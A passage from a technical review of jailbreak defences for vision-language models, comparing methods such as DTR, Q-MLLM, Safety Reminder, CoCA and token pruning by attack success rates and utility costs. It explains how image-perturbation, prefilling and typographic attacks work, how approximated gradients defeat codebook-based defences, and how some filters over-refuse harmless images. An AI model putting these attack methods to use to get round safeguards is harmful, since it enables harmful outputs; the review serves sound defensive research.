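| Average of ten attacks | 64.4 | 26.0 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

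DTR clearly beats ShiftDC but is only slightly better than AdaShield. The rates on the blank images are consistent with 55 inputs, so DTR and AdaShield differ by one successful attack there.

DTR's advantage over AdaShield is that it preserves more of the model's performance on ordinary tasks. On LLaVA with Llama 2, the average over MM-Vet's six abilities is 39.7 without a defence, 38.2 with DTR and 30.7 with AdaShield. The maths score fell from 29.2 to 23.8 under DTR, which Jiang and colleagues consider negligible. These DTR scores match the appendix's results for λ = 1, although the stated default is 0.1. The appendix gives ASRs of 15.8% for λ = 1 and 9.2% for λ = 0.1, so the best safety and utility figures may come from different settings. On MME, DTR lowered LLaVA-1.5's perception score from 1473.9 to 1448.6 and raised its cognition score from 277.9 to 285.4.

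Answers took an average of 3.65 seconds without a defence, 4.01 with DTR, 5.24 with AdaShield and 10.66 with ShiftDC, which has to generate a caption. AdaShield's time is surprisingly long for the static version, which added very little time in SafePTR's tests on LLaVA-1.5.

DTR's performance depends on the choice of layer more than Jiang and colleagues suggest when they call its sensitivity marginal. On the strongest HADES attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was 27.6% at layer 1, 23.7% at layer 7, 15.9% at layer 14 and 18.1% at layer 28. The choice of reference prompts matters less. Directions from four different mixtures of datasets gave ASRs between 15.9% and 21.2%, and one based only on harmful requests about animals worked about as well against other topics.

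DTR also lowered ASR on newer models, which had less room for improvement. On the strongest HADES attack, ASR fell from 23.1% to 3.5% for InternVL-2.5-26B and from 11.2% to 8.4% for Llama 4 Scout.

On VLGuard questions that pair harmful text with a safe image, DTR cut the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 66.5% to 7.4%. The share that GPT-4o judged harmful fell only from 4.7% to 3.1%, so nearly all the extra refusals replaced answers already judged harmless. Jiang and colleagues label the first measure correctly in their appendix, but their main text overstates the result by describing the drop from 66.5% to 7.4% as a drop in judged harm.

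Jiang and colleagues used a picture of a man and a dog in a burning building to show that one factor for the whole image does not work. With every factor set to 0.5, the model said the man was holding a fire extinguisher, which they marked as a hallucination. With DTR, the model also mentioned a fire extinguisher, but they marked that answer as accurate.

### Pushing towards refusal without finding harmful tokens

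DTR lowered ASR on blank-image inputs from 47.3% to 7.3%, even though a blank image has no harmful tokens to turn down. Without the ASR for the same prompts and no image, the 47.3% doesn't show that the blank image did any harm, although Jiang and colleagues see it as evidence that even a blank image causes a large safety shift. Luo and colleagues found that the success of JailBreakV's text jailbreaks hardly depends on the image.

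DTR may work here because it can steer the last hidden state by adjusting 576 factors, one for each of LLaVA's visual tokens. It would then be like a perturbation attack in reverse, changing the factors until the model moves towards refusal. If so, a low factor shows only that reducing the token helps push the model towards refusing, not that the token is adversarial. Jiang and colleagues present their factor maps as a way for operators to find adversarial tokens, but the blank images are a reason to doubt that use.

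The main risk of pushing every input towards refusal is that the model will refuse harmless requests. The stable MM-Vet scores suggest that DTR seldom blocks ordinary questions. In the grenade example, the model still described the picture when the user only asked what was in it. But Jiang and colleagues did not run a larger test with harmless questions about dangerous-looking images.

### Replacing tokens with entries from a codebook

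*Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) proposes making visual tokens more like text tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary, so that an attacker can no longer change them gradually.

Q-MLLM uses vector quantisation, which rounds each vector to the nearest entry in a list called a codebook. Write *e*<sub>1</sub>, *e*<sub>2</sub>, … for the entries and *h* for the vector of one image patch. The model replaces *h* with

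$$\tilde{h} = e_k, \qquad k = \arg\min_i \lVert h - e_i\rVert^2$$

Take a codebook with three two-dimensional entries, (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4).

| Patch vector | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (4, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 4) | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.5) | 1.25 | 9.25 | 13.25 | (0, 0) |
| (1.4, 0.9) | 2.77 | 7.57 | 11.57 | (0, 0) |
| (1.9, 0.2) | 3.65 | 4.45 | 18.05 | (0, 0) |
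| (2.1, 0.2) | 4.45 | 3.65 | 18.85 | (4, 0) |

If a perturbation moves the first vector to the position of the second, the language model still receives the same input. The third vector is close to a boundary, so a change of 0.2 turns it into the fourth, and its replacement changes by 4. Rounding therefore removes small changes within a cell and magnifies those that cross a boundary.

Q-MLLM applies this step between the projector and the language model. Its patch codebook has 16,000 entries, so each of the 576 patches carries about 14 bits of information, and a whole image carries about one kilobyte.

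### Retraining the model

DTR works on a finished model, but Q-MLLM requires retraining because the language model has to learn what the codebook entries mean. Zhao and colleagues follow LLaVA's two training stages and train the codebooks together with the projector in the first, on 558,000 captioned images. Part of the loss pulls patch vectors and codebook entries together:

$$L_{\text{vq}} = \lVert \tilde h - \mathrm{sg}[h]\rVert^2 + 0.25\,\lVert h - \mathrm{sg}[\tilde h]\rVert^2$$

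The marker sg means that training treats the term inside it as a constant, so the first half moves the codebook entry towards the patch vector, and the second moves the vector towards the entry. In the second stage, Q-MLLM freezes the projector and codebooks and trains the language model on 665,000 conversations about images.

Both training stages together took 30.1 hours on an H100 graphics card, compared with 29.3 for LLaVA-1.5. The extra time is small for a developer who is training a model anyway, but protecting a finished model this way requires the whole training run.

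### Recognising harmful images

Besides the patch vectors, CLIP produces one vector that summarises the whole image. LLaVA discards this vector, but Q-MLLM keeps it and rounds it to one of 128 entries in a second codebook. A further training loss pulls the rounded vector towards the language model's representation of the image's caption, so that images with similar meanings are rounded to the same entry.

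Zhao and colleagues then label the entries using a small calibration set of 50 images for each harmful category and 500 neutral ones. An entry gets a harmful label if more than 60% of the images that map to it belong to one harmful category. For example, an entry with 18 gun pictures and two neutral ones is labelled "gun", while an entry with five of each stays neutral. When a new image maps to a harmful entry, Q-MLLM refuses at once, regardless of the question.

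The filter caught an average of 75.9% of harmful images, compared with 66.8% for SafeCLIP, the next-best filter tested. It also flagged 3.6% of neutral images. Changing the calibration images or the 60% threshold had little effect on the results.

But the harmful categories include alcohol, cigarettes and knives as well as guns, blood, pornography and insulting gestures. Q-MLLM refused to describe 76% of the pictures with alcohol and 83% of those with knives. It might also refuse a user who asks for the price of two bottles of wine, as in the DiffPure example. The 3.6% figure excludes such refusals because it covers only images without these objects. Unlike DTR in its example, the rule also can't separate a harmless question about a grenade from a request to build one.

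### The 100% result and its exceptions

Zhao and colleagues report "perfect" defence against jailbreaks except in one case. Their defence success rate is the share of attacks that did not produce a toxic answer. The attacks used here, ImgJP and VAA, come from earlier papers and both optimise the image's pixels. The limits on ImgJP's pixel changes are given in steps out of 255.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Q-MLLM-7B (%) | InstructBLIP (%) | InstructBLIP with codebooks (%) |
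|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, change of at most 8 | 58.5 | 100 | 60.2 | 100 |
| ImgJP, no limit | 26.2 | 100 | 33.2 | 100 |
| VAA, no limit | 50.0 | 97.5 | 55.0 | 97.5 |
| FigStep | 43.0 | 96.6 | 43.2 | 90.2 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 64.8 | 96.5 | 66.4 | 87.8 |

The claim holds only for the perturbation attacks. VAA used 40 prompts, and the single failure was a request for a tweet defending a racist use of crime statistics. Q-MLLM also complied with this request without any image, so the codebook did not cause the failure. After Zhao and colleagues edited the model's response to that prompt, the rate rose to 100%.

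That explanation doesn't account for the failures on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. Q-MLLM gave no harmful answers when it received their harmful prompts as text alone, so adding the images caused the 3.4% and 3.5% failure rates. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix.

The Q-MLLM paper attributes the model's success on FigStep to a loss of detail that weakens the harmful content. If so, part of the measured safety may come from misreading, because the metric counts an irrelevant answer as a successful defence. Q-MLLM can still read some text, since it scores 19.4 on MM-Vet's reading questions, only slightly below LLaVA-1.5's 21.2.

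The comparison with LLaVA-1.5 may also favour Q-MLLM. Zhao and colleagues name Llama 2 as Q-MLLM-7B's language model, although the reference they give is for Vicuna, which LLaVA-1.5 uses. Llama 2 refuses more often than Vicuna. In DTR's tests on JailBreakV prompts with noise images, undefended LLaVA had an ASR of 10.6% with Llama 2 and 56.5% with Vicuna. The best control would be the same model retrained on the same data without codebooks. The InstructBLIP results partly make up for the lack of this control, since they show a similar gain on a second architecture.

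### What each method gives up

DTR needs extra computation and memory for every input because it runs gradients through part of the model four times and stores intermediate results. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, and an operator can switch it off or adjust λ for a particular use.

Q-MLLM takes only 4% to 6% longer per answer, but it discards visual detail from every picture, including harmless ones. On POPE, a test of recognising whether particular objects are in a picture, it averaged 78.9, compared with 83.3 for LLaVA-1.5. Its MM-Vet score was also lower, at 27.9 compared with 29.2. It did better on ScienceQA, at 66.2% compared with 61.2%, possibly because of a difference in language model or training.

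Further training on a newer LLaVA's training data raised Q-MLLM-7B's MM-Vet score to 29.8 and its POPE average to 83.9. Zhao and colleagues present this as a way to recover the losses, but they report no attack results for the retrained version.

### Do blocked gradients make a model robust?

Perturbation attacks usually follow gradients, but the exact gradient through a codebook is zero almost everywhere, because a small change within a cell doesn't change the codebook's output. Zhao and colleagues argue that this blocks such attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the attacker's loss in one ImgJP run fell below 50 after 500 steps. On Q-MLLM, it fell for about 250 steps and then levelled off at a much higher value.

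The initial fall shows that the attack received at least some useful signal. Zhao and colleagues needed a similar signal to train the projector, which comes before the codebook, so they used an approximate gradient that passes through the rounding step. An attacker can use the same approximation to carry the gradient back through the image encoder to the pixels.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) described this weakness in defences for image classifiers. Its attack runs the real defence forwards but, when computing gradients, replaces the rounding with a smooth function, such as one that returns its input unchanged. In the codebook example, the exact gradient at (1.9, 0.2) is zero, but the approximate gradient can still point right, and a small step in that direction crosses the boundary. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a defence that only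 hides gradients makes successful perturbations harder to find but does not remove them.

Research on other models with quantised images supports this concern. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) jailbroke one such model on 47.5% of prompts with its real quantiser in place. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) tested UniTok-MLLM, which combines a quantised image encoder with Llama 2. Pixel changes of at most 2/255 cut its average accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks from 66.9% to 10.0%. Training the encoder on perturbed images raised accuracy under attack to 45.2%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by about four points.

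Rounding doesn't reliably remove small pixel changes either. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked the medical model LLaVA-Med through its quantised encoder. Random noise changed 75% of the codebook entries without harming the answers. Two attacks each changed nearly all the entries. One left 98% of the answers intact, while the other moved the vectors about twice as far and left only 1% correct. The damage depended on the distance to the new entry. They also found that several defences for such encoders lost nearly all their apparent benefit once the attacker approximated the gradients.

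None of these experiments used Q-MLLM. Most tested attacks meant to cause wrong answers, which may be easier than causing a jailbreak, and Q-MLLM's codebook could turn out to be harder to attack. But the plateau in the loss shows only that one kind of search stopped making progress, and blocked gradients alone are not evidence of robustness. Zhao and colleagues concede that they can't guarantee protection against searches that don't use gradients. They expect such attacks to be difficult because the attacker has only 16,000 patch entries to work with, but across 576 patches those entries can form 16,000<sup>576</sup> different images, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

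## Defences that act while the answer is being written

DTR, Q-MLLM and most of the pruning methods act before the model starts its answer, so they can rely only on the image and the question. But a successful jailbreak always ends in harmful text, wherever the attacker hid the request, and the model writes that text one token at a time. Some defences therefore check or steer the answer as the model writes it.

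### Warnings at the end of harmful answers

The Safety Reminder method (*SafetyReminder*, Tang, Xin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) is based on the observation that jailbroken models often comply with a harmful request and then add a warning. In one example, the answer lists steps for breaking into someone's computer and ends with a warning that this is illegal and unethical without consent.

Tang and colleagues recorded where safety-related words occur in the answers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Most came near the beginning or the end. When an attacker forced the answer to begin with harmful text (a prefilling attack), the words shifted towards the end. They call this "delayed safety awareness" and argue that a jailbreak suppresses the model's recognition of harm only temporarily.

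A closing warning is weak evidence that a model has recognised harm, because the model may just have learned that texts on dangerous subjects tend to end with a disclaimer. The hidden states are better evidence. Tang and colleagues compared these states for 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording but different images. The states for the two groups were separable when the answer began, overlapped partway through, and separated again once the defence had inserted its learned tokens. The difference is present at the start and then fades, so "delayed" is not quite the right word for the model's recognition.

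### What Safety Reminder inserts, and when

The inserted tokens form a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors used in place of word vectors. They don't correspond to actual words, so training can give them any values. Safety Reminder uses four of these vectors, which for LLaVA-1.5-7B means 16,384 trainable numbers. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Training begins with a classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether the model is dealing with something harmful. Tang and colleagues ran 256 harmful and 256 harmless text prompts through the model and took the last token's hidden state *h* at the top layer. They found the few directions *V* along which these states vary most and fitted

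$$p = \sigma\big(w^{\top}V^{\top}(h-\mu)+b\big)$$

where μ is the average hidden state, *w* and *b* are the fitted numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability.

They then trained the soft prompt on 512 examples, half of them harmful. Each consists of an image, a question, the opening of an answer cut off at a random point, and the four vectors. After a harmful opening, the model should switch to a refusal. After a harmless one, it should continue as if nothing had been inserted. The loss is

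$$L = L_{\text{gen}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{cls}}$$

where *L*<sub>gen</sub> measures how improbable the model finds the desired continuation, and *L*<sub>cls</sub> measures how badly the classifier separates the two kinds of example after the vectors.

When the model is in use, the program pauses after every 16 tokens, appends the four vectors and runs the classifier. If the probability of harm exceeds 0.8, the program keeps the vectors and the model continues from them, usually with a refusal. Otherwise the program removes them and the model continues its answer.

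### How well it works

The table gives attack success rates (ASR) in percent, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. ImgJP perturbs the image, GCG appends an optimised string to the text, and BAP changes both.

| Attack | LLaVA-1.5: undefended | LLaVA-1.5: Safety Reminder | Qwen2-VL: undefended | Qwen2-VL: Safety Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 74.9 | 2.6 | 26.6 | 0.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 58.2 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 1.3 |
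| SPA-VL | 45.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| ImgJP | 86.6 | 4.4 | 97.4 | 8.0 |
| GCG | 94.0 | 5.0 | 79.0 | 9.0 |
| BAP | 97.0 | 4.0 | 82.0 | 9.0 |
| Average | 76.1 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 4.7 |

The SPA-VL result means less than the others because the harmful training examples came from the same collection. Safety Reminder stands out for working against writing in images, perturbed pixels and altered text. Gradient Token Masking was much weaker when the attacker had also changed the text. ASTRA, the best competing defence in these tests, averaged 13.3% on LLaVA-1.5 and 7.8% on Qwen2-VL, although it did slightly better than Safety Reminder on ImgJP.

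The defence had little effect on ordinary use. MM-Vet scores rose slightly, from 27.9 to 28.0 on LLaVA-1.5 and from 52.3 to 52.6 on Qwen2-VL. Refusals rose from about five to about eight of MM-Vet's 218 questions on LLaVA-1.5, and from about eight to about nine on Qwen2-VL.

In *The Safety Reminder*, an earlier version of the work, Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025) made a comparison that helps show whether timing matters. They trained a second soft prompt on the same data but placed it before the answer, as part of the input. On LLaVA-1.5, the two prompts did about equally well on three collections of harmful requests, with average ASRs of 3.9% for the input prompt and 3.2% for the one inserted during the answer. On perturbed images, the ASR was 61.8% with the input prompt and 3.6% with the inserted one. On Qwen2-VL, the corresponding figures were 53.0% and 7.9%. The prompts also differed in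 training, since only the inserted one was trained with half-written harmful answers. Still, the result suggests that an optimised image can override an instruction given before the answer but is much less effective against one inserted during it.

The AAAI version's ablation casts some doubt on the idea that the method merely revives an awareness the model already had. Without a defence, four of the attacks had an average success rate of 78.4% against LLaVA-1.5. Training the vectors with only the classifier loss reduced this to 74.7%, training them with only the loss for producing the right continuation reduced it to 19.7%, and using both losses reduced it to 6.2%. A signal that a classifier can read is therefore not enough to make the model refuse, and most of the protection comes from training the vectors to produce a refusal.

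### Reading a safety signal midway through a text

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, October 2025), which presents a method for text-only models, offers independent evidence that such a signal exists. Chat models mark the start of each of their turns with a few fixed tokens, called the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues inserted this header again in the middle of an answer and found that the hidden states there separate harmful answers from harmless ones. A linear classifier on these states was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, while the same kind of classifier did consistently worse on the last word the model had written.

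This may explain why the groups in Tang and colleagues' plots overlapped partway through the answers. The hidden state of an ordinary word has to help predict the next word, so it may not clearly indicate whether the whole text is harmful. Tokens that carry no content, such as those in a header or a soft prompt, could collect that information more cleanly.

The classifier might do well just by detecting the topic of the text, but a second version of the method needs no classifier. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the inserted header and stops the answer if they contain a refusal. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions with prefilling attacks, in which Gemma-2-9B had to continue a harmful answer already 500 tokens long. Across four collections of requests, the model refused at most 1.3% of the time without the header and between 79% and 94% of the time with it. With the classifier,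 the rate was at least 99.7%. On DeepSeek's model, the header produced fewer refusals but the classifier still caught nearly every attack, so the signal was again present even when the model did not refuse.

The classifier also flagged only 0.4% of XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. None of the token-level defences for images has a comparable result.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the method against image attacks. It might transfer, because the answer is text even when the request comes in a picture. In their plots, disguised harmful requests were hard to tell from harmless ones before the answer began and became easier to tell apart as it grew. But multimodal training changes a language model, and an optimised image stays in the context, where it could also affect the hidden states at the header.

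### CoCA: amplifying a safety prompt

Safety Reminder and Any-Depth Alignment check the answer at intervals. Two other methods, which serve as baselines in SafePTR's tests, change the choice of each token. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *CoCA*, found that a safety prompt makes a model somewhat more cautious about harmful images, and looked for a way to strengthen that effect. Their method computes the scores for the next token twice, with the safety prompt (*z<sub>S</sub>*) and without it (*z*<sub>0</sub>), and exaggerates the difference:

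$$z_{\text{CoCA}} = z_S + \alpha\,(z_S - z_0)$$

A softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities. The main experiments use α = 4.

Suppose the model is about to answer a harmful request and has three candidates for its first token. "Sure" and "To" lead to compliance, and "I" leads to "I'm sorry".

| Candidate | Score without prompt | Score with prompt | CoCA score | Probability without prompt | Probability with prompt | Probability with CoCA |
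|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 67% | 51% | 3% |
| To | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 24% | 28% | 7% |
| I | 2.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 9% | 21% | 90% |

With the safety prompt alone, a refusal is still unlikely. The prompt raises the score of "I" and lowers the score of "Sure", and CoCA amplifies this change enough to make a refusal the most likely choice. For a question about the colour of a bus, the prompt should hardly change the scores, so CoCA would have little to amplify.

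On real attacks, the gain depends on the kind of image. The table gives ASRs for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over six MM-SafetyBench scenarios.

| Image | Undefended (%) | Safety prompt (%) | CoCA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 57.2 | 43.3 | 25.5 |
| Generated picture | 25.6 | 22.3 | 18.6 |
| Both | 62.5 | 60.5 | 47.7 |

CoCA can only amplify the prompt's effect. The prompt had almost no effect on the combined images, where nearly half the attacks still succeeded. On FigStep, the attack success rate fell from 76.0% to 42.7%.

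The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. On images with writing about illegal activities, a short prompt lowered ASR from 52.5% to 36.0%, and adding CoCA lowered it further to 17.5%. A longer prompt that listed crimes such as drug trafficking, hacking and fraud lowered ASR to 41.2% by itself, but adding CoCA raised it to 54.6%, slightly above the undefended model's rate. Gao and colleagues suggest that a complex prompt yields a confusing difference. Another possible explanation is that naming crimes in a prompt makes words about them more likely, which does little harm until CoCA multiplies the effect. Gao and colleagues also tailored the prompt to each scenario, which an operator can't do without knowing what users will ask.

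Effects on ordinary ability were mixed. The MM-Vet score rose from 31.6 to 32.8, while the total MME score fell from 1726.9 to 1704.8.

### Immune: scoring candidates with a reward model

Immune gets its safety judgement from a second model. A reward model is a network trained to give texts a score, in this case for safety, and Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Immune*, use one while the answer is being generated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give the score of a candidate token *w* as

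$$\text{score}(w) = \log \pi(w \mid x, y) + \lambda\, R(x, y, w)$$

where π is the model's own probability for the token, *x* is the input, *y* is the answer so far and *R* is the reward. Elsewhere they describe Immune as retrieving safety examples from a memory, but the formula is the description that fits Ghosal and colleagues' own summary.

Immune scores only the model's most likely candidates and draws the next token with probabilities proportional to the exponential of these scores. For a given λ, this is the best compromise between a high average reward and staying close to the model's original probabilities. With λ = 1 and invented rewards, the choice from the CoCA example becomes:

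| Candidate | Log-probability | Reward | Score | Probability with Immune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | −0.41 | −1.5 | −1.91 | 16% |
| To | −1.41 | −1.0 | −2.41 | 10% |
| I | −2.41 | 2.0 | −0.41 | 74% |

Immune doesn't need the protected model to respond to a safety prompt, so it can work where such a prompt has no effect for CoCA to amplify. It does depend on how well the reward model can judge an answer that has barely begun. Ghosal and colleagues report that Immune reduced the success of text jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.6 by 57.82% compared with the undefended model. Immune also has much lower ASRs than CoCA in SafePTR's tables, although the figures there for both methods look unreliable.

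Such methods choose from a shortlist of candidates, so they can't pick a refusal that isn't on it. *SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limit for a related defence, which re-ranks the shortlist using a small classifier of hidden states. On FigStep, the defence lowered ASR from 35.2% to 1.8% for Qwen2.5-VL but only from 42.8% to 23.4% for LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-1.5 has weaker safety training, so refusals are probably on its shortlist less often. MM-Vet scores fell by 5.3 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.4 for LLaVA-1.5, but rose by 9.4 for Qwen3-VL. Applying the classifier beyond the first few tokens added little. Harmful and harmless answers also became harder to tell apart in later tokens, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about ordinary words.

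All these methods either push towards refusal or leave the answer alone. Liu and colleagues' own defence, SafeCoDe, can also make refusal less likely. A separate model first judges whether the request is safe in the scene shown, since asking how to run faster is harmless in a park but not beside a cliff. For about the first five tokens of the answer, SafeCoDe then raises the scores of refusal words if the request was judged unsafe and lowers them if it was judged safe. This addresses over-refusal directly, but the separate model makes the main decision before the answer starts.

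### Seeing the request or seeing the answer

A defence that prunes the input has to find harm in the image and the question. In a FigStep attack, that means recognising a few printed words as dangerous. Safety Reminder can act later, once the model has turned those words into the opening of an answer. It also works the same way whether the attack came through pixels, printed words or a role-play template, which may be why its results are so even across attacks.

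Classifiers and reward models that judge the safety of the answer are weak against text that looks innocent. They would probably miss a planted web address, as ECSO often did, whereas Gradient Token Masking can stop an injection whose output seems harmless.

### The cost of each token

Defences that act while the answer is being written keep adding time until it is finished. Input pruning mostly runs once, and OOD-VTP also reduces the compute needed for every later token.

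In SafePTR's comparison, CoCA roughly doubled LLaVA-1.5's time per answer, because it runs the model twice for each token, and Immune added 41%. But all three times, including the undefended model's, match those published in the Immune paper to the hundredth of a second. The comparison's average ASRs for AdaShield and Immune also match that paper, though they disagree with SafePTR's detailed tables. Chen and colleagues therefore probably took these figures from the Immune paper. If so, the undefended model and SafePTR were timed on different graphics cards, and the 4% slowdown calculated from their times is unreliable.

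Periodic checks add less delay. In the earlier version of Safety Reminder, LLaVA-1.5's speed fell from 62.7 to 55.9 tokens per second. This adds 1.9 milliseconds per token, or about 31 milliseconds per check, which is roughly the time the model takes to write two tokens. Zhang and colleagues measured about 25 milliseconds per check for Any-Depth Alignment, regardless of the answer's length, whereas an external guard model needed nearly 500 milliseconds for an answer of 10,000 tokens. SafeSteer slowed Qwen2.5-VL by 5%, from 97.9 to 93.0 tokens per second.

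### What the user receives

When an input defence works, the user gets a refusal or an irrelevant answer from the first word. CoCA and Immune can also produce a refusal from the start, but Safety Reminder first checks after 16 tokens, when a streaming chatbot has already displayed them. In Tang and colleagues' example, the user sees the start of an answer about a phishing attack, then an apology and advice on protecting against phishing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can also let a few harmful tokens through.

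The opening of a long set of instructions is usually useless to an attacker, but an insult or a false claim about a person can fit into 16 tokens. ASR may not include this leak, because the judge grades the whole answer and can rate one that ends in a refusal as safe.

An operator could hold back each block of 16 tokens until it passes the check, which would delay the first words by about 0.3 seconds at LLaVA-1.5's measured speed. But the first block would already have gone out if the classifier raised the alarm only at the second or third check. For text-only models, *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a guard model with a rollback mechanism, so that unsafe text need not remain in the answer.

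A false alarm in Safety Reminder need not interrupt the answer, because the soft prompt is also trained to let harmless answers continue. In the earlier version, the detector flagged about 55 of 400 harmless prompts on LLaVA-1.5 at least once. A 256-token answer is checked 16 times, so if the checks were independent, a false-alarm rate of just under 1% per check would be enough to flag that many prompts. Yet the model refused only about four of MM-Vet's 218 questions, compared with one when undefended.

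## Which tokens carry the attack, and what removing them costs

Unlike a defence that checks the model's answer, one that deletes, masks or weakens tokens has to identify which input tokens carry the attack. The methods described so far use very different rules to choose them.

| Defence | Tokens it targets | Share affected | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafePTR | Least similar to a safety instruction | 10% of the image and 10% of the text | Two early-middle layers |
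| Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP) | Heavily attended and unlike a safety instruction | 10 of the 144 visual tokens left by fast pruning | Every layer |
| OOD-VTP | Least attended by the second half of the text | 25% to 75% of the image | One layer |
| Gradient Token Masking (GTM) | Largest gradient | 5% of the image | Before the first layer |

Three of the four defences act on a tenth of the image or less. The exception is OOD-VTP, which gets its best FigStep result by deleting three quarters of the image. The most direct evidence that a small subset of tokens matters comes from the sliding-window test behind GTM, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran on optimised images in *Localization then Neutralization*.

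SAP and OOD-VTP are close to opposites. If a user asks about a pistol in a photograph, the pistol's tokens get a lot of attention from the text. SAP would probably weaken them, whereas OOD-VTP would keep them and delete the tokens around them.

None of the four papers reports how many tokens the rules pick in common, though this would take little work to check. SafePTR deletes about 58 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, and two random sets of 58 would share about six. A much larger overlap between two methods would suggest that they had found the same thing, while an overlap near six would suggest that each disrupts attacks in its own way.

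Whether a defence acts on the text prompt may matter more than any of these choices. Chen et al. and Wang et al. measured almost the same attack success rate (ASR) on FigStep for undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B. SafePTR and the text version of SAP brought it below 10%, while SAP on the image alone left it near 48%. Among defences that score tokens by a fixed rule, the large reductions in ASR on FigStep come from those that act on the text prompt.

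### Is the background harmful or protective?

The papers disagree most clearly about background tokens. Chen and colleagues found that several background tokens deviated strongly from the safety instruction, and suggest that these tokens help weaken the model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues think the background protects the model by drawing attention away from harmful objects. Gu and colleagues made models refuse more often by deleting tokens that receive little attention from the text. In an ordinary photograph, these probably include much of the background.

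Some of this disagreement is about what "background" means. Chen and colleagues mean regions that look inconspicuous to a person. Wang and colleagues mean, in practice, whatever a fast pruning method discards. Gu and colleagues don't use the term and use attention instead. An attention sink in a patch of sky looks like background to a person, but it receives heavy attention, so OOD-VTP would keep it, and a fast method that ranks tokens by attention might too.

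SafePTR and SAP both report ASR for LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, with judges from the same family (GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini), so the model, attacks and metric can't explain the difference between their results. The methods differ in how much of the image they remove and for how long. SafePTR removes a tenth of the image for two layers, and in its printed example the deviant tokens include armed figures as well as background. The fast methods permanently remove three quarters of the image and mostly keep the main objects.

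Both results can be true at once. In the earlier example of Wang and colleagues' formula, harmful tokens contributed 30 to the attention sum and the background 90, so the harmful share was 25%. If SafePTR removes 10 from the harmful contribution and 5 from the background's, the harmful share falls to 20/105, or 19%. Removing a few background tokens therefore matters little if some harmful tokens are removed with them. Chen and colleagues base their case against the background on maps of deviation. They never deleted the background tokens alone to test whether attacks became less successful.

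FigStep's images show harmful text on a plain white background, with no harmless scene. The five fast methods with separate results still raised ASR on FigStep from 51.6% to between 57.2% and 63.0%. If losing the background caused this increase, the background must have been protecting the model by absorbing attention rather than by showing harmless content.

### Does the layer explain it?

SAP and OOD-VTP are harder to reconcile, because both papers examine the removal of tokens that matter little to the question. The best candidate explanation for their disagreement is the layer at which tokens are removed. TRIM and PruMerge discard tokens before the language model receives them. On FigStep with Qwen2.5-VL, OOD-VTP works best at layers 13 to 17, where the text tokens already carry some information from the image.

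Gu and colleagues' efficiency figures allow a closer comparison than their main tables do. Qwen2.5-VL has 28 layers, and without pruning it processes 16,128 visual tokens across them, or 576 per layer. With FastV, the total is 12,384, which fits a deletion of 25% after layer 2:

$$2\times 576 + 26\times 432 = 12{,}384$$

OOD-VTP has results for the same share, with the deletion presumably at layer 13.

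| Setting on Qwen2.5-VL | FigStep refusals (%) | MME | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 19.0 | 2295 | 861 |
| FastV, 25% after layer 2 | 0.0 | 2146 | 799 |
| OOD-VTP, 25% | 25.5 | 2310 | 855 |

If that reading of the token count is right, removing the same share of tokens by a similar rule either eliminated refusals or increased them, depending on when the tokens were removed. Removing them early also reduced reading ability ten times as much as removing them later.

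The layer can't be the whole explanation, because the same early pruning with FastV raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on HADES from 8.5% to 29.8%. HADES shows the harmful subject as both writing and a picture, while FigStep shows it only as writing, so a model that loses some tokens early may still recognise the subject in HADES. The model also matters, since FastV raised LLaVA-OneVision's refusals on FigStep from 16.4% to 18.4%.

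Gu and colleagues also tested VTW, a baseline that removes every visual token after a certain layer. On MM-SafetyBench, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's refusals from 23.3% to 34.3%, more than OOD-VTP did (31.4%), so it is unclear whether the choice of tokens matters once the text tokens contain information from the image. But on FigStep, VTW reduced the model's share of harmless answers from 13.6% to 0.6%, so removing every visual token only works for some attacks.

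The metrics could also make the results appear to conflict. Suppose 100 attacks produce 54 harmful answers, 20 refusals and 26 irrelevant answers before pruning, and 60, 28 and 12 after it. Wang and colleagues would call the pruning harmful because ASR rose, while Gu and colleagues would call it helpful because refusals rose. Gu and colleagues grade misreadings separately but don't publish how many there were, so FastV's 0% on FigStep could reflect misreadings as well as successful attacks.

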